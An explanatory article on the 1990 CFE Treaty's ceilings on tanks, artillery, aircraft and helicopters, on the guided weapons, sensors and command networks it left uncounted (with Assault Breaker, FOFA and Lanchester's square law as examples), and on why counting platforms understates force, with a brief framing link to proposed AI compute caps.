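# Precision weapons, sensors and command networks outside the CFE Treaty's ceilings, and the comparison with AI compute caps

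## What did the CFE Treaty limit?

Twenty-two states signed the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, or CFE Treaty, in Paris on 19 November 1990, as the Cold War was ending. It set numerical ceilings on battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. It set no ceilings on guided munitions, most sensors or the networks that connected the two, although Soviet officers had argued since the early 1980s that these would decide a future war. Proposals to limit artificial intelligence by counting computer chips raise a similar question about how much a count of hardware can miss.

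### Parties, area and purpose

Sixteen of the signatories belonged to NATO, the Western alliance that included the United States and Canada. The other six were the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, the remaining members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact after East Germany became part of a united Germany that October. Formally, the parties were the states, not the alliances. The White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), which President George Bush sent to the Senate, pointed out that the limits would therefore continue to bind every state even if its alliance dissolved. The Warsaw Pact ceased to exist as a military alliance on 31 March 1991, four months after the signing.

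The treaty applied from the Atlantic to the Urals. This area included all of the parties' land territory in Europe, including islands. In the Soviet Union, it covered everything west of the Ural River and the Caspian Sea. North America, Soviet Asia and part of Turkey lay outside the area, so a tank in Texas or Siberia did not count toward the limits.

According to the preamble, the parties wanted a secure and stable balance of conventional (non-nuclear) forces at lower levels than before, and to remove disparities that endangered stability. They also wanted, "as a matter of high priority", to eliminate the capability for launching a surprise attack and for starting large-scale offensive action in Europe. American officials told the Senate that these aims were the standard for judging whether the treaty had worked.

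The treaty responded to Western governments' fear, held for some forty years, that the Soviet Union's larger armoured forces could overrun Western Europe. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), which recommended ratification, traced part of the nuclear arms race to the same fear, since every NATO strategy had relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet advantage in conventional ones.

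### The ceilings and the Soviet lead

Article IV gave the two groups of states identical ceilings. The Federation of American Scientists' online history, *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, lists those ceilings alongside the holdings that governments declared on the day they signed.

| Category | Ceiling for each group | Ceiling for any one state | NATO states' holdings, November 1990 | Warsaw Pact states' holdings, November 1990 |
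|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 25,091 | 33,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 | 20,620 | 26,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 5,939 | 8,372 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,736 | 1,701 |

The Pact states had 8,100 more tanks than NATO, about 8,500 more armoured combat vehicles, 6,300 more artillery pieces and 2,400 more combat aircraft. The two sides were level only in attack helicopters, and neither had reached the ceiling for those. The tank ceiling was the same for both sides and lower than what either held, so the side with more tanks had to cut more. The Pact states had to give up 13,191 tanks, or 40 per cent of what they had declared. NATO's cut was 5,949 tanks, or 24 per cent, and part of it was voluntary, because the NATO states had jointly set themselves a lower limit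 than the treaty's. NATO did not have to cut any combat aircraft.

Even these figures understate the lead that Western governments had set out to remove. Before the signing, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles to storage sites east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. The Senate committee attributed the move partly to cuts Moscow had announced and agreements with its neighbours to bring troops home, and partly to the Soviet defence establishment's wish to keep equipment out of reach of the treaty's destruction rules. American officials had predicted that the Soviet Union would have to destroy some 100,000 pieces of equipment, but by November 1991 the committee put the number at about 23,000. The United States would have to destroy none if it handed surplus weapons to its allies as planned.

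Another limit, the "sufficiency rule", capped any single state at roughly a third of the two groups' combined limit, which for tanks meant 13,300 out of 40,000. In practice the rule constrained only the Soviet Union, because no other country had forces near that size. It left Soviet holdings about one third below NATO's total. The committee said openly that the treaty would reverse Soviet conventional superiority in Europe, not just end it.

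The treaty also limited where equipment could be kept, because its aim was to prevent a sudden attack. Article IV lays out nested zones with the tightest limits in the middle. In a central zone of Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, each group could keep no more than 7,500 tanks in active units. Over the whole area, each group could have only 16,500 of its 20,000 tanks in active units and had to keep the rest in designated storage sites. Aircraft and helicopters had no zone limits, because they move so easily that inspectors could hardly have verified them.

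Governments had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force in July 1992 to reduce their holdings to the ceilings. They did this mostly by destroying equipment. A state could cut up a tank, blow it up, deform it or smash it with a wrecking ball, and the other parties had the right to send inspectors to watch. It could also convert a limited number of vehicles to civilian use, for example as bulldozers or fire engines. The parties exchanged figures on their holdings every year and accepted inspections at their bases so that they could check each other's numbers.

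### One item, one count

Under Article III, every item inside the area that met one of the treaty's definitions counted as one against the ceiling for its category, unless it fell under one of seven exceptions, including those for vehicles still in manufacture, museum pieces and equipment awaiting export. Items counted regardless of which service held them, so a tank with the naval infantry counted the same as one with an armoured division, though Moscow disputed this until June 1991.

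The exceptions were deliberately narrow. The American government's analysis, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, gives the example of a state that had for years kept about 50 tanks purely for research. If it then declared 500 research tanks and left them out of its total, the other parties could treat this as a breach, because an exception had to fit the state's normal practice. Whoever claimed that an item did not count had to prove it.

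A tank's age and quality had no effect on the count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, an annex to the treaty, lists each type that counted as a battle tank in November 1990. The list includes the T-34, the Soviet tank of the Second World War, and the T-80, which was then among the most modern in Soviet service. The Western types include the M-47, an American design of the early 1950s, and the M-1 Abrams. Each tank counted as one toward the ceiling of 20,000, so 20,000 T-34s counted the same as 20,000 T-80s, although the T-80s would have made a much stronger force.

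The other categories work the same way. The combat aircraft list includes both the MiG-15 of the Korean War and the MiG-29. The artillery list includes both a Skoda howitzer with the model year 1914 in its name and the Smerch, a modern Soviet multiple rocket launcher.

Upgrades did not change the count either. All models and versions of a listed type counted as that type, so a T-72 with a better gunsight was still one T-72. States had to notify one another when a new version entered service, but the agreed technical data for a tank were only the type, national name, main gun calibre and unladen weight, with photographs of the outside. For a combat aircraft, they were only the type and name. The forms had no entry for sights, radios, fire control or ammunition.

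The ceilings also allowed governments to replace old weapons with new ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* describes a provision meant to make this easier, under which a state at or near its limit could take a certain number of older items out of service, stop counting them, and bring in modern ones. The Senate committee noted that NATO allies with surplus modern equipment could pass it to allies with older equipment, so that only the oldest items in each category needed to be destroyed. NATO would have about a quarter fewer tanks, and they would be newer on average than before.

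In one category, armoured combat vehicles, the negotiators did sort weapons by how dangerous they were. Each group could have 30,000 of these vehicles, but no more than 18,000 could be of the more heavily armed kinds: infantry fighting vehicles, which carry a cannon of at least 20 millimetres, and vehicles with a gun of at least 75 millimetres. The rest had to be armoured personnel carriers, which usually have lighter weapons. According to the American analysis, the purpose was to reduce the offensive potential of mechanised formations. But gun calibre is a crude measure of quality, and an old fighting vehicle still counted the same as a new one within the sub-limit.

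The ceilings applied only to *platforms*, meaning vehicles, guns, aircraft and helicopters that carry or fire weapons and that an inspector can count individually. The five categories together are usually called treaty-limited equipment. The platform was also the treaty's *unit of account*, the thing an agreement counts to decide whether a party is within its limit. Earlier East–West talks in Vienna, on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions, had instead spent about 15 years trying to limit the number of soldiers, and they ended in February 1989 without a workable and verifiable result. The CFE negotiations began in the same city a month later and produced a treaty in about 20 months.

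Counting platforms measures only part of military strength. Another part comes from *force multipliers*, capabilities that make each weapon more effective without adding to the number of weapons. For example, new night sights could let a battalion of 50 tanks fight at night as well as by day, but it would still have 50 tanks. Equal ceilings on platforms therefore produce an equal balance only if the two sides' multipliers are roughly equal, or if numbers matter so much more that the difference can be ignored. Western governments had good reason to deal with the numbers first, because the Soviet lead of thousands of tanks was obvious.

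Little of the treaty still operates. Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, according to Antena 3's *Zelenski suspendă prevederile tratatului internațional din 1996 care limita numărul de tancuri*. On 3 October 2026, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Kyiv is seeking a law to suspend the treaty for Ukraine, according to Ukrinform's *ウクライナは防衛能力の制限を受け入れない＝シビハ宇外相* (2026).

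## Which capabilities fell outside the ceilings?

Article II of the treaty defines the five limited categories. Together with the Protocol on Existing Types, it sorts military equipment into three classes:

- **Limited:** equipment that meets the definition of one of the five categories and counts toward a ceiling.
- **Reported:** related equipment, such as lightly armed helicopters and bridge-laying vehicles. Governments had to declare it and accept inspections of it, but for the most part they could own as much as they liked.
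- **Absent:** everything else, including all ammunition. Governments neither limited it nor reported it.

### Tanks and armoured vehicles

Article II defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn through a full circle. The definition also requires, in more general terms, good cross-country mobility, a high level of protection and heavy firepower, mainly from a high-velocity gun aimed directly at the target. Neither the definition nor the technical data that governments exchanged covers sights, radios or ammunition.

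Unladen weight excludes ammunition, fuel, spare parts, the crew and their kit, and removable reactive armour (explosive blocks that disrupt an incoming warhead). An army could therefore add reactive armour and better ammunition to a tank without changing any measurement used in the definition.

The general description takes priority over the figures. According to the analysis that the White House sent to the Senate, the negotiators did this so that the parties could respond to new technology. Its example is a future vehicle that does a tank's job with a gun that is smaller than 75 millimetres but more capable. The Joint Consultative Group, where all the parties discussed problems with the treaty, could change the figures to cover such a vehicle, but only by consensus.

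The definition of an infantry fighting vehicle does mention guided weapons. Besides its cannon, such a vehicle has "sometimes an antitank missile launcher". Because the launcher is optional, it doesn't affect the classification.

### Artillery

Article II defines artillery as guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers with a calibre of 100 millimetres or more that deliver mainly indirect fire, meaning fire along an arc at ground targets the crew usually cannot see. An 82-millimetre mortar falls outside the definition whatever ammunition it fires.

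The CFE Treaty's ceilings apply to rocket artillery launchers but not to the rockets they fire, so an army could buy any number of rockets for the same launcher. Each launcher also counts once whether it fires unguided rockets that scatter over a wide area or guided rockets that each steer toward a chosen point.

Accuracy did influence one decision about what to count. The Soviet Union had a 100-millimetre antitank gun that could also deliver indirect fire, and on calibre alone it might have qualified as artillery. According to the White House's analysis, the negotiators left it off the list because it was relatively inaccurate in that role. They added a rule that any future large-calibre gun designed for direct fire would count if it also had an effective indirect-fire capability, so a sufficiently accurate gun could enter the artillery total.

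The rules for destroying surplus weapons also focused on the body of the platform. The treaty's reduction protocol required a government to present for destruction the fuselage of a combat aircraft, or the hull, any turret and other specified parts of a self-propelled gun. It could dispose of the remaining parts as it chose. On that wording, it could remove a fighter's radar and fit it to another aircraft.

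### Where guidance and sensors did matter

Guided weapons had the most influence in the helicopter category, where they helped determine whether a ceiling applied. The treaty defined an attack helicopter as one equipped to use guided weapons against armour, other ground targets or aircraft, with an integrated fire-control and aiming system for those weapons. A helicopter with only guns, unguided rockets or bombs was a combat support helicopter, which governments had to report but did not have to limit.

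The treaty divides attack helicopters into specialised ones, designed primarily to use guided weapons, and multipurpose ones. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee listed the American Cobra and Apache, the Italian Mangusta and most versions of the Soviet Mi-24 Hind as specialised. These counted as attack helicopters permanently, apart from a small exception for some Mi-24s. Multipurpose helicopters could leave the count if their owner removed their ability to use guided weapons.

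Some models therefore appear on the lists of both multipurpose attack helicopters and combat support helicopters. According to the American government's analysis of the lists, which the Federation of American Scientists published under the heading *Article XXII*, governments had to classify each of these helicopters by its weapons capability. Inspectors could look inside any that were declared as support helicopters. Here the treaty did distinguish between similar airframes by their equipment, but each helicopter that qualified as an attack helicopter counted as one toward the ceiling, regardless of the range, accuracy or number of its missiles.

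The test for combat aircraft was broader. NATO's negotiators wanted to count any aircraft that could fly and deliver munitions, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Warsaw Pact states wanted to classify aircraft by mission, which would have excluded defensive interceptors and combat aircraft used for training. The final text is closer to NATO's position and covers fixed-wing and variable-geometry aircraft that are armed and equipped to attack targets with guided missiles, unguided rockets, bombs, guns or other weapons.

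The treaty's definition of combat aircraft also covers any version of an armed aircraft that performs another military function, such as reconnaissance or electronic warfare (for example, jamming enemy radar). A fighter rebuilt to carry cameras instead of bombs still counted as one combat aircraft. This is the clearest case of a ceiling covering equipment for finding targets, but the ceiling applied only because the airframe belonged to an armed type.

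A reconnaissance version of a bomber counted against the aircraft ceiling, but the negotiators excluded up to 100 Soviet Mi-24 attack helicopters from the helicopter ceiling. These were the R and K versions, which had equipment for reconnaissance, for spotting targets or for sampling chemical, biological or radiological contamination.

Electronics also mattered when a government wanted to remove older two-seat training aircraft from the count. Each state could reclassify up to 550 as unarmed trainers, including no more than 130 MiG-25Us. *Article XXII* required the state to first make sure that they had no weapon mountings, weapon controls, aiming equipment, or reconnaissance and electronic-warfare systems, including the antennae. The negotiators could therefore write detailed rules about electronics, but they used them only to decide whether an aircraft counted.

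NATO's members chose not to use this option because they trained pilots on two-seat versions of modern aircraft such as the F-16, which were fully capable of combat and too valuable to disarm.

### Reported but not limited

This class includes *look-alikes*, which look like an armoured personnel carrier or infantry fighting vehicle and share its chassis, but cannot carry an infantry squad and have no gun or cannon of 20 millimetres or more. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the American M-113 personnel carrier alone had 21 types of look-alike.

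A vehicle had to be on the agreed list to be exempt from the ceilings. The parties listed only one version of the Soviet BTR-40 troop carrier, the BTR-40 CP, whose initials apparently stand for "command post". All the other versions counted towards the ceilings, even any that could no longer serve as troop carriers. Command equipment could enter the treaty's records through vehicles like the BTR-40 CP, but governments had to report only the vehicle, not the radios or computers inside it.

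Whether an armoured vehicle counted toward the treaty's ceilings could depend on its interior fittings. The Soviet Union used most of its MT-LB armoured vehicles to tow antitank guns and wanted to keep them out of the treaty. Under the compromise, an MT-LB became a look-alike, which did not count, if its owner removed the squad's seats on the left side and welded in ammunition racks at six or more points. The Soviet Union reported that it had 10,200 MT-LBs when it signed the treaty and that only 1,300 of them remained unmodified. The 8,900 excluded vehicles equalled nearly 30 per cent of each group's ceiling on armoured combat vehicles.

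The reported class also included combat support helicopters, unarmed transport helicopters and primary trainer aircraft. Bridge-laying vehicles, which carry and lay a bridge so other vehicles can cross rivers and ditches, were a partial exception. The treaty limited the number each group could keep in active units, but not the number in storage.

In a declaration attached to the treaty, governments promised to keep no more than 430 land-based naval aircraft in each group of states and no more than 400 in any one state. These aircraft did not count toward the ceiling on combat aircraft. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the promise was not legally binding and did not cover aircraft designed for maritime patrol.

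### What was absent

The next table compares capabilities in the absent class with the nearest definition in the treaty.

| Capability | Nearest definition | Why it fell outside |
|---|---|---|
| Guided shells, rockets, bombs and missiles | Artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters | The definitions cover the platform that fires the weapon. |
| Surface-to-surface missile launchers | Artillery | The list of artillery includes rocket launchers but no missile launchers. |
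| Air-defence missiles | Artillery | Artillery fires at ground targets. |
| Purpose-built radar aircraft | Combat aircraft | They are unarmed and are not versions of an armed type. |
| Satellites | None | No category covers spacecraft. |
| Command posts in buildings, tents or trucks | Look-alike vehicles | Only the armoured vehicles on the agreed lists had to appear in reports. |
| Data links and other communications equipment | None | No category covers them. |
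| Warships and the aircraft based on them | Combat aircraft | The treaty covers forces on land, and aircraft based on carriers are exempt. |

The exclusion of surface-to-surface missiles is less obvious than the others. The treaty's detailed list of artillery includes only guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers, but its general description covers large-calibre systems that deliver mainly indirect fire at ground targets, which might seem to include missile launchers. American senators understood the treaty to exclude these missiles. When they recommended ratification in November 1991, they suggested that a later agreement might limit short-range surface-to-surface missiles and air-defence equipment, which this treaty had left out.

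The definition of a combat aircraft covered a fighter with a reconnaissance camera but not the E-8 JSTARS, an American aircraft designed to watch the movements of an entire army. The E-8 is based on the Boeing 707 airliner and has a large radar that tracks vehicles on the ground. It does not meet the definition because it carries no weapons and has no armed version. It does not belong to any of the reported categories either.

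The treaty does deal with satellites and command structures in other ways. Governments could check compliance using "national technical means", which included reconnaissance satellites, and the parties agreed not to interfere with them. Governments also had to describe the command organisation of their land, air and air-defence forces. These descriptions let the other parties learn which headquarters commanded a brigade, but not how quickly it could send the brigade target information.

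### Armed drones

The definition of a combat aircraft does not require a pilot on board. A fixed-wing drone that carries guided missiles appears to fit it, since the drone is armed and equipped to attack targets. An unarmed observation drone does not, unless it is a version of an armed type, in which case it should count as a reconnaissance version of a fighter does.

Drones that destroy themselves by crashing into a target are harder to classify. Article II describes an aircraft that attacks by "employing" weapons, and a government could argue that such a drone is itself a munition.

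It is unclear whether the parties ever agreed on how to count armed drones. If a government did not report a drone as a new type of combat aircraft, another could ask the Joint Consultative Group to consider it, but the group needed consensus to settle the question. The Soviet Union had already left its Blackjack bomber undeclared because it was a strategic weapon, and the other parties accepted this although Article II has no exemption for strategic aircraft.

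### Example: an artillery battalion

Suppose an independent artillery battalion has 18 multiple rocket launchers with unguided rockets. Over a year, it receives guided rockets, live video from a small unarmed drone, and a digital network that sends target coordinates from the drone's operator to the launchers. Its government's annual declaration then lists the battalion's name, location, place in the chain of command, and holdings of each type of limited or reported equipment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Vehicle Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2017) likewise lists British holdings by equipment type.

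The table shows how the declaration would treat these improvements and, for comparison, three other possible changes.

| Change to the battalion | Effect on the declaration |
|---|---|
| Guided rockets replace unguided ones | None: it still has 18 pieces of artillery. |
| The battalion receives video from an unarmed drone | None, if the drone is not a version of an armed type. |
| Radios and computers in trucks connect the drone to the launchers | None. |
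| An armoured command vehicle on the look-alike list joins the battalion | One more look-alike, which does not count toward a ceiling. |
| The army modifies the launchers into a new version of the same type | The government notifies the other parties of the new version, but the total is still 18. |
| Two more launchers arrive | The total rises to 20. |

The three improvements the battalion received do not change its declaration. Two extra launchers with the old unguided rockets would have had to appear in it. They would also have required a separate notice within five days, because they would have increased the battalion's counted equipment by 11 per cent, above the 10 per cent threshold.

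## How do sensors, networks and guided weapons multiply a fixed number of launchers?

An artillery battalion with guided rockets, drone video and a digital network still counts as 18 launchers, but each one may destroy many more targets. American planners wanted this kind of gain in the 1970s because they did not expect NATO to match the Warsaw Pact's numbers. William Perry, who ran research at the Pentagon, told the Senate in 1978 that guided weapons could help deter war "without having to compete tank for tank". According to *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), he called these weapons "force multipliers" because they greatly increased a force's effectiveness for a moderate investment and used guns and aircraft that the United States already had. Perry wanted American forces to see every important target on the battlefield, hit any target they could see,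 and destroy any target they could hit.

### From finding a target to destroying it

Soviet officers called the combination of sensors, a command centre and long-range guided weapons a *reconnaissance-strike complex*. A commander would assemble the parts for a particular task rather than keep them together as a permanent unit, and the same sensor could serve several complexes at once (Vego 1990, *Recce-Strike Complexes in Soviet Theory and Practice*).

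1. Find the target. An aircraft flies behind its own front line and scans enemy territory with radar. The radar picks out moving vehicles by the slight change that their motion makes to the frequency of the returning signal.
2. Locate it. Computers and operators work out the column's position and direction, and compare the radar's report with those of other sensors, such as drones or receivers that pinpoint enemy radios.
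3. Pass the data. Radio links carry the position to a command post.
4. Decide. A commander chooses whether to attack and with which weapon.
5. Fire. A launcher or an aircraft sends a missile toward the place where the column should be when the missile arrives.
6. Guide. The missile first steers by instruments that measure its own motion. The radar follows both the missile and the column, and a data link sends corrections. Over the column, the missile releases *submunitions*, small weapons that each search for a vehicle.
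7. Assess. Sensors scan the area again so that the commander can decide whether to fire again.

The General Accounting Office, which audits programmes for Congress, divided the American version into more steps. Its *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981) lists 11 steps between the radar's first scan and the explosion of the warheads, all of which have to succeed.

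Striking quickly matters as much as striking accurately, because the target moves. According to Vego, an army using the older method scouted a target once before planning the attack and again just before striking, and an armoured unit could leave in between. A column driving at 20 kilometres an hour covers about 3.3 kilometres in ten minutes and 60 kilometres in three hours. A submunition that searches for its target can make up for some of the 3.3 kilometres, but not for the 60. One American type scanned for tanks as it glided along a strip 500 to 1,000 metres wide and typically several kilometres long.

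That type was the terminally guided submunition, which flew into the tank. The alternative, the sensor-fuzed submunition, fired a metal slug at the tank from about 100 metres away, without steering toward it. According to Van Atta and colleagues, sensor-fuzed submunitions were five to ten times cheaper, but terminally guided ones searched an area about 50 times larger and could pierce thicker armour.

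### Strike complexes and fire complexes

Soviet theorists also wrote of *reconnaissance-fire complexes*, which linked sensors to guns and rocket artillery. These were mainly tactical, serving a division or similar force in its own battle. Reconnaissance-strike complexes used missiles and aircraft and were operational, serving the armies and groups of armies that fight a whole campaign. *Soviet Responses to FOFA*, a chapter of a 1987 study for the US Congress, reports that Major General Belov of the Soviet Army drew this distinction.

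The ranges are less clear. Vego cites a Western estimate of 50 kilometres for tactical complexes and up to 300 for operational ones, but elsewhere he gives about 500 for operational complexes.

Of these weapons, the CFE Treaty counted the guns, rocket launchers and aircraft, but not purpose-built launchers for surface-to-surface missiles.

### Follow-on Forces Attack

NATO expected the Warsaw Pact to attack in successive waves, or echelons, so that a NATO division that had survived one assault would soon face fresh troops. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, warned that he might have to ask for permission to use nuclear weapons within days of an attack. In November 1984, the allies endorsed *Follow-on Forces Attack* (FOFA), a concept he had promoted for using long-range conventional weapons against Pact ground forces that had not yet reached the fighting.

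The Office of Technology Assessment's *New Technology for NATO*, a 1987 study for Congress, stresses that FOFA was a mission and not a particular weapon. Its purpose was to delay, disrupt and destroy the later echelons so that the defenders would meet fewer of them at a time. NATO commanders could attack the combat vehicles, their supplies or their command posts, or destroy a bridge just before a unit needed to cross it.

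The concept also addressed NATO's difficulty in moving troops along the front. Each ally defended its own sector of West Germany's border, and the Pact could concentrate its forces against the weakest sector. A missile launcher with enough range could support a neighbouring corps without leaving its own sector, so longer range also allowed the same number of launchers to cover more of the front.

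Some critics of this spending argued that it was more efficient to wait until the targets were close. Others doubted that the later echelons would matter much, because the Soviet Union might put most of its strength into the first attack. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that deeper attacks would have less direct effect on the battle and give the Pact more opportunity to compensate. By 1987, most interest was in shorter ranges than Rogers had first proposed, and European governments were willing to consider joint work on weapons with a 150-kilometre range.

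### Assault Breaker

The hardware that Soviet officers had in mind was American. Andrew Marshall, who headed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, recalled in his foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002) that Americans laid the groundwork while Soviet theorists thought through the consequences. Vego lists the programmes that Soviet journals treated as prime examples: Assault Breaker, the Precision Location Strike System, the Joint Tactical Missile System and the JSTARS radar aircraft.

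DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, set up Assault Breaker in 1978 to test whether the whole chain could work against armour far behind the front. It was a test of a concept, and DARPA mostly combined parts that the Army and Air Force were already developing. To encourage competition, it paid for two versions of each main part:

- Hughes and Norden built rival versions of Pave Mover, an airborne radar that could track vehicles and guide missiles.
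- Martin Marietta adapted the Patriot air-defence missile into the T-16, and LTV adapted the Lance battlefield missile into the T-22.
- General Dynamics developed a terminally guided submunition, and Avco developed Skeet, a sensor-fuzed one.

The early tests covered one component at a time. Dispensers released munitions stably at supersonic speed, and infrared seekers mounted on towers and aircraft found their targets. Millimetre-wave radar seekers failed their free-fall tests, and DARPA dropped them from the programme in late 1980.

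The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, an online reference work, lists 14 subsequent flights with complete missiles in 1981 and 1982, ten with the T-16 and four with the T-22. The T-16 had a range of about 100 kilometres and the T-22 about 120, and each could carry 20 submunitions. Most of the flights had problems. In the last test, after several failures, five General Dynamics submunitions each hit a different stationary tank, while Skeet hit nothing in the final tests.

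Five hits out of five is not conclusive, because a submunition that hit only 55 per cent of the time would do as well in about one in 20 such tests. The tanks were also standing still, and a ground radar stood in for Pave Mover. Van Atta and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the submunitions were released. In one passage the test combines missiles and submunitions, and in another aircraft drop the submunitions. According to the *Directory*, nobody ever tested the system against several moving targets at once, the situation it was meant for.

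GAO had anticipated some of this in February 1981. The Assault Breaker demonstration would only simulate data processing, command and communications, which connect the sensor to the weapon, and an Army study had called the planned test conditions benign. The demonstration therefore showed that most of the parts could work, but not that they would work together in a war.

### What the services fielded

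The programme ended in late 1982, and the Army and Air Force developed its parts separately. The table shows the main outcomes, including those of related programmes.

| Programme | Job in the chain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pave Mover | Find and track vehicles, guide missiles | Became JSTARS, which was still in development in 1990 |
| SOTAS, an Army helicopter radar | Find moving vehicles | Ended in favour of JSTARS |
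| Precision Location Strike System | Locate enemy radars and other transmitters | Returned to low-level development in 1987 without a production order |
| BETA, a data-processing project | Combine reports from many sensors | Stayed in Europe and became a working system there |
| Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS) | Strike deep targets from the ground | Entered low-rate production in January 1989, without anti-tank submunitions |
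| Skeet | Destroy armoured vehicles | Entered Air Force service in the 1990s in an unguided dispenser |
| Brilliant Anti-Armor submunition | Destroy armoured vehicles from ATACMS | Reached the Army in small numbers in 2002; cancelled in 2003 |

DARPA's *Assault Breaker* credits the programme with laying the foundation for JSTARS and ATACMS, both of which entered service. That credit is fair for the individual components, but Van Atta and colleagues point out that the integrated system "never really occurred in the form envisioned". As late as 2003, JSTARS could not send course corrections to a missile in flight, so the "guide" step that DARPA had set out to demonstrate was still missing.

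They attribute much of the delay to the Army and the Air Force. The Army would have had to depend on an Air Force radar that might be in use elsewhere when the Army needed it. The Air Force would have had to support Army missiles instead of attacking deep targets with its own aircraft. New missiles also competed for money with M1 tanks and F-16 fighters. In 1978, a senior general told a DARPA manager that the Army didn't like missiles.

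The Army became more willing once ATACMS could use a launcher it was already buying. The missile fits a modified version of the Multiple Launch Rocket System, a tracked vehicle that fires artillery rockets, so the Army did not need a new kind of unit. With ATACMS on board, the vehicle could reach targets far beyond the range of its rockets, but it still counted as one piece of artillery under the CFE Treaty.

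When governments signed the treaty in November 1990, the United States had nothing in service that joined all seven steps against moving tanks. The first ATACMS warheads scattered bomblets meant for softer targets, such as missile sites and supply depots. Much of the multiplier that the treaty left out was still to come.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model with invented numbers shows how large that prospect was. Two sides have 1,000 launchers each and fire equally often. The expected effect of a shot is the product of three probabilities: that the side finds a target, that the target is still there when the weapon arrives, and that the weapon then destroys it.

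| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the target | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance that it is still there | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a kill | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Expected kills per shot | 0.003 | 0.24 |
| Expected kills if every launcher fires once | 3 | 240 |

With the same number of launchers, side B destroys 80 times as many targets per round of fire as side A. An inspector who counted launchers would find the two sides equal, but side A would need 80,000 launchers to match side B.

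Three improvements together produce the gap. Side B's sensors are 3 times better, its faster communications give it a factor of about 2.7, and its munitions are 10 times better. These factors multiply because each chance applies only to the shots that got through the previous step. If side B had side A's slow communications, it would expect 90 kills. Its faster radios and computers raise this to 240, with the same launchers and warheads.

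This simplified model assumes that targets don't run out, that two launchers never attack the same target, and that each shot destroys at most one. A missile with 20 submunitions might destroy several, so the last chance in the model would become an expected number of kills, which can be greater than one.

### Lanchester's square law

How many extra weapons would make up for a disadvantage in quality when two forces shoot at each other? Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed an answer during the First World War. Suppose that forces A and B can each see and fire at the other. Let *A* and *B* stand for their numbers, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one unit of each force destroys enemy units. Each side then suffers losses in proportion to the number of enemy units shooting at it:

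dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by *aA* and the second by *bB* makes their right-hand sides the same, −abAB. It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle. If that quantity is positive, force A still has units left when force B has none. A force's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its number:

strength = effectiveness × number²

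A larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more units, so its strength grows with the square of its numbers. Two forces are equal when *aA*² = *bB*², so a side can offset a ratio of numbers equal to the square root of its advantage in effectiveness. A fourfold advantage in effectiveness offsets a twofold gap in numbers, and the 80-fold advantage in the example offsets a gap of √80, or about 8.9.

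At equal numbers, even the smaller of these advantages is decisive. If 1,000 units fight 1,000 enemy units and each is four times as effective as an opponent, the law predicts that 866 of them will remain when the enemy has none. With an 80-fold advantage, 994 will remain.

The law also gives a rough way to compare a treaty's cuts with improvements in quality. In November 1990, the Pact states' declared tanks outnumbered NATO's by 1.32 to 1. The square of that ratio is 1.75, so NATO could have offset the gap with tanks 75 per cent more effective than the Pact's. A cut from 25,091 tanks to 20,000 reduces strength by about 36 per cent, and making each remaining tank 57 per cent more effective would restore it. These gains are far smaller than the 80-fold one in the example.

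The square law applies only when both sides aim at individual targets and move on as soon as one is destroyed. Artillery that fires blindly into an area cannot do this, and its results also depend on how many targets the area contains. Strength is then effectiveness times the number of weapons, rather than its square. Under this linear law, an 80-fold advantage in effectiveness offsets an 80-fold disadvantage in numbers. A network that shows gunners which targets remain can therefore both raise their effectiveness and move them from the linear law toward the square law.

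Real battles depart from the equations in other ways. On a narrow road, only the leading vehicles can fire, however many wait behind them. Armies usually retreat long before the last unit is lost. A launcher with two guided missiles loses its advantage after two shots. In Follow-on Forces Attack, a missile launcher could often attack tanks that could not shoot back. So the square law is best used as a warning against comparing numbers alone, not as a forecast.

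### Doubts about the chain

The side with the better technology also depends on a long sequence of steps, all of which must work. If each of the 11 steps in GAO's sequence succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the whole sequence would succeed only 31 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it would succeed 57 per cent of the time. Robert Fossum, the DARPA director who approved Assault Breaker, worried that it was "fragile" because it linked many capabilities that nobody had proved in combat.

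The Office of Technology Assessment raised the same problem in 1987. Every function in a concept was necessary, so each part had to work, and the parts had to work together. But the office also judged that most of the technology already existed or was in the later stages of development, and that NATO could gain something useful before it had fixed every weakness. Both judgements can be true because a weak part reduces the effect of the whole system without eliminating it, as a missing part would.

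The office worried more about countermeasures than about engineering. It considered advanced submunitions the only means of killing modern tanks in significant numbers beyond the close battle, but was uncertain whether an enemy could defeat their seekers and warheads. Infrared seekers, which detect the heat of a tank's engine, work less well through cloud and smoke. If countermeasures reduced side B's chance of a kill from 0.5 to 0.05, its advantage would fall from 80-fold to eightfold.

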